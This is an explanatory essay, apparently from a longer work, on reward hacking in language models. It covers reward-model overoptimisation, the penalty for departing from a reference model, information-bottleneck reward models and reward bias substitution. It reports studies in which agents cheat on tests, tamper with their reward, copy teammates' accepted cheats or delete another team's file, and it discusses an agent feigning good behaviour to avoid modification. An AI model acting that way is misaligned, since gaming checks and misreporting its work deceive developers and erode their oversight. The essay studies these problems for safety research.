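AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win at Go, and they could reward it for exactly that. Developers of language models usually have to reward an approximation of what they want. They might reward code for passing a set of tests, or use a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the developers intended, for example by altering the tests or by writing answers that are longer but no better.

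An ordinary reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts people's choices from the difference:

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(y′) − r(y)])

Developers fit a reward model to a record of people's choices between answers, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the usual logistic formula, an answer that scores 1 point more should win 73% of the time. People tend to choose the more detailed of two answers, and detailed answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes the general problem, in which a reward mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. A reader may want a long answer only because it is likely to explain more, but a model can write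 a longer answer that explains no more than a short one.

### Why stronger optimisation can make answers worse

Suppose that half of a model's answers are poor, 49% are good, and 1% are confident padding. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 2, but the padding is really worth 0. Developers usually maximise the average score minus λ times the divergence from the original, or reference, model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best policy for this objective as

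π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x,y)/λ]

where x is the prompt. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| λ | Good answers | Padding | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 70% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The true value rises at first, because good answers replace poor ones, and then collapses as padding replaces both. The reward model gave the wrong score to only 1% of the original answers, so a test on those answers would hardly have shown the fault.

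Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, saw a similar rise and fall when they trained language models against an ordinary reward model without a penalty. They used GPT-4 as a judge, and it preferred the trained models' answers less and less in the later stages of training.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers of all the leading models use reinforcement learning, so training on reward doesn't by itself determine how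 often a model cheats.

The results also depend on the test. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

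Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen only an empty record.

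These tests measure agents' behaviour rather than their aims. Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent might have been trying to score well with an imagined grader, or it might have learned to finish tasks by the shortest route.

### Does reward become the agent's aim?

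In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner predicts that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning won't come to value reward above all and for its own sake. An agent rewarded for binning rubbish, for example, may come to pursue full bins instead. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to reach, from a success metric, which learning uses to adjust the agent. After training ends, the agent still acts to reach target states, but learning no longer adjusts it. Reward is a success metric by design, but whether it also becomes a target state depends on what the agent has learned.

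*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* replies that several kinds of agent can earn high reward. One pursues reward itself, another follows habits that reward has shaped, and a third has an unrelated long-term goal and might behave well in training to avoid being modified. If they all behave alike in training, reward can't favour one over another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that these agents may behave very differently after training, and acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

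Selection in training may still favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* argues that training makes a pattern of reasoning more common if it goes along with high reward, and that reward-seeking always does. An agent that cares about full bins gets less reward than a reward-seeker whenever the reward doesn't match how full the bins are, for example when a faulty sensor registers an empty bin as full. The reward-seeker's advantage grows with the number of such faults in training. But the result also depends on how often the starting model reasons about reward at all, because training can only select reasoning that occurs.

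Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo, found a way to measure this tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the alternative, and the other copy read the reverse. The *grader gap* is

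(how often copy 1 uses the style) − (how often copy 2 uses it)

If copy 1 used the style in 80% of its programs and copy 2 in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences matters because otherwise a model that had only learned that graders like a style might use it because it assumed users like it too.

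Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. The late-stage model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one honesty test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model with weaker hacking habits changed much less.

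In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They report that the model broke serious rules in simulated tests and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand.

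These results are strong evidence that training on reward can produce an agent that pursues reward, at least when the training environments often reward cheating. They count against Turner's prediction but don't refute it, because the grader gap doesn't distinguish an agent that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. An experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* fits Turner's view better. A model trained on examples of cheating in which the prompts asked for the cheat did not learn to cheat. It presumably learned something about following instructions instead. That experiment used demonstrations rather than reward, but it shows that the same behaviour in training can produce different dispositions.

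A better grader would reduce the opportunities for hacking, but it would not determine what the agent pursues. Højmark and colleagues point out that even an agent trained with a perfect grader might behave differently where nobody is grading.

### The penalty for departing from a reference model

The usual objective for language models looks much like policy compression. Both subtract an informational cost from reward, and both lead to a policy of the form

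(a baseline probability) × exp(reward / price)

In policy compression, however, the baseline is how often the agent takes each action overall, P(a), which changes as the agent learns. In the usual training of language models, the baseline is the reference model's probability for each answer to the particular prompt.

A simpler penalty, for departing from a fixed distribution p that is the same in every state, helps to show the difference. For any single action,

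log [π(a|s) / p(a)] = log [π(a|s) / P(a)] + log [P(a) / p(a)]

Averaging over states and actions gives

average D(π(·|s) ‖ p) = I(S;A) + D(P(A) ‖ p)

The penalty is therefore the policy complexity plus a term that measures how far the agent's overall action frequencies, P(A), differ from p. That term is never negative and is zero when p equals P(A), so the smallest possible penalty is the policy complexity.

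This connection no longer holds when the reference depends on the state. The table gives each cost in bits for the earlier example of the red and green lights, assuming the reference model presses the matching button 90% of the time.

| Policy | Policy complexity | Departure from pressing each button half the time | Departure from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
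| Match 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always press red | 0 | 1 | 1.74 |
| Press at random | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

Always pressing red is one of the two simplest policies, but it departs furthest from the reference model. The penalty for such departures favours the reference model's behaviour, however complex that is. A language model's reference policy responds in detail to each prompt, so staying close to it means keeping that detail.

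This makes the penalty useful against hacks that the reference model rarely produces. In the padded-answer example, padding stayed rare until λ became small. But if the reference model already pads half its answers, the same penalty makes the padding harder to remove.

As in policy compression, the effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that training with two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore produce different policies, so a developer can't judge how far training will move a model by checking the rankings alone.

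### Bottlenecks inside reward models

The penalty on the policy leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a way to attack them directly, by putting an information bottleneck inside the reward model. Miao and colleagues later tested the method more widely. The network turns each answer into a noisy code Z and calculates the score from the code. Training maximises

I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z|Y)

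where X is the pair of answers, Y is which one people preferred, and β now sets the price of information that doesn't help to predict the preference. This is the superfluous information from the task with eight stimuli and two buttons.

The researchers trained language models with the new bottleneck reward model and with an ordinary one, and GPT-4 compared the answers. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did with the bottleneck on requests that test harmlessness.

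| Reward model with a bottleneck, compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 69.7% | 24.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary reward model plus the penalty for departing from the reference model | 29.7% | 32.5% | 37.8% |

The bottleneck did much better here than using neither method, but worse than the usual penalty. On requests that test helpfulness, however, it clearly beat the penalty, winning 62.1% of comparisons and losing 14.7%.

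The bottleneck also made the reward models better at predicting preferences in unfamiliar data. Across four language models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points, with an average of about 2. On familiar data, accuracy hardly changed in most cases. The case for compression predicts this pattern, although the effect is small.

Miao and colleagues then noticed that the codes of hacked answers were far from those of the model's answers before reinforcement learning. When they also penalised that distance, the new method beat the usual penalty on the harmlessness requests, by 33.9% to 27.1%. Like the usual penalty, the added one discourages departures from earlier behaviour, but it measures them in the reward model's code instead of in the probability of each word. Compression helped by providing a good measure of these departures, but it didn't remove the need to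 penalise them.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that general compression "cannot guarantee" the removal of any particular bias. For example, suppose a reward model can check either whether an answer flatters the user, which takes 1 bit and predicts people's choices 80% of the time, or whether the answer is correct, which takes 3 bits and predicts them 95% of the time. If compression limits the model to fewer than 3 bits, it can use only the flattery check.

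| What the code keeps | Bits in the code | Bits about the preference | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | **0.06** |
| Correctness | 3 | 0.71 | **0.48** | 0.03 |

The objective favours the code for correctness at the lower penalty and the code for flattery at the higher one. Flattery predicts the recorded choices, so nothing in the objective marks it as irrelevant.

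Li and colleagues therefore target a named bias, such as which answer is longer. They train the reward model to maximise the information its predictions carry about the answers, minus a penalty on the information they carry about that bias. On one benchmark, this lowered the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468. A language model trained with the method averaged 66.20% on nine tests of ability, compared with 62.83% before reinforcement learning and 62.80% with the general bottleneck.

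The general bottleneck did better in their test of flattery. They added "Yes, you are right" to some answers in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer began with those words. The bottleneck was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in all nine versions. In the version with the most misleading training data, its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary model and 86.2% for the method in which they named the bias.

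Two methods also restrict what a reward model can use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) requires the code to be sparse and non-negative. Two versions of the method gained 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points on a benchmark's hard questions, where superficial features conflict with quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should affect the score from those that shouldn't. The resulting model's scores for mathematical answers barely changed with answer length.

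### When removing one bias creates another

Even a correctly identified bias can be hard to remove safely. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change its confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

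Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that an answer's length and confidence both help to predict the reward model's score. When longer answers no longer raise the score, sounding confident becomes the easier way to raise it. They call this *reward bias substitution*, and prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish it from a real improvement, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. It appears only in the new answers the trained model produces, so developers can detect it by evaluating those answers and tracking several biases at once. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule it out.

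A bottleneck has the same problem. It may remove length from the code but keep confidence, and a test on old answers would show only that length had been removed. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that reward models often share the same errors, so combining several of them is not a complete solution either.

### Would a simpler policy cheat less?

Developers could also compress the agent itself. Whether this would discourage cheating depends on how often cheating earns more than honest work. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 points in every environment, while cheating earns 1 point where the grader has a flaw and nothing elsewhere. An agent that only maximises reward should cheat wherever it finds a flaw.

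With a penalty of 0.2 points for each bit of policy complexity, the best policy depends on how many environments have a flaw. If one in ten does, cheating only in the flawed environments gains 0.05 points on average but adds a penalty of 0.09, so the best policy is always to work honestly. If half do, the best policy cheats in 85% of the flawed environments. Compression would therefore help most where developers have already fixed most of their graders. It would have been much less useful in Anthropic's 80 hackable environments.

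The same penalty can remove a distinction developers want. An agent may need to recognise the rare request that it should refuse, or the rare case in which a passing test doesn't mean that the code works. If recognising those cases earns little extra reward in training, a policy that ignores them does better once the penalty is counted, just as ignoring the coin did when it was almost always at the end of the level.

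A preference for short descriptions could work against the developers in another way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reward-seeking is a plausible result of training partly because it is a simple goal. "Do whatever the grader rewards" covers programming, medicine and poetry in a few words, whereas a full account of what people want in each would be very long. But "do what the user means" is also short, so simplicity alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. *Fitness-Seekers* also points out that several other goals close to reward-seeking are equally simple.

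A reward-seeking agent and a well-intentioned one have the same policy complexity if they take the same actions throughout training, so measuring it can't distinguish them either. Their internal codes might differ, because the reward-seeker must track the grader. A penalty on the information in those codes could discourage this tracking when it brings no extra reward, but not when it often reveals a flaw the agent can exploit for more reward. Researchers could test the penalty by training two copies of a model, one with it and one without, and comparing their grader gaps.
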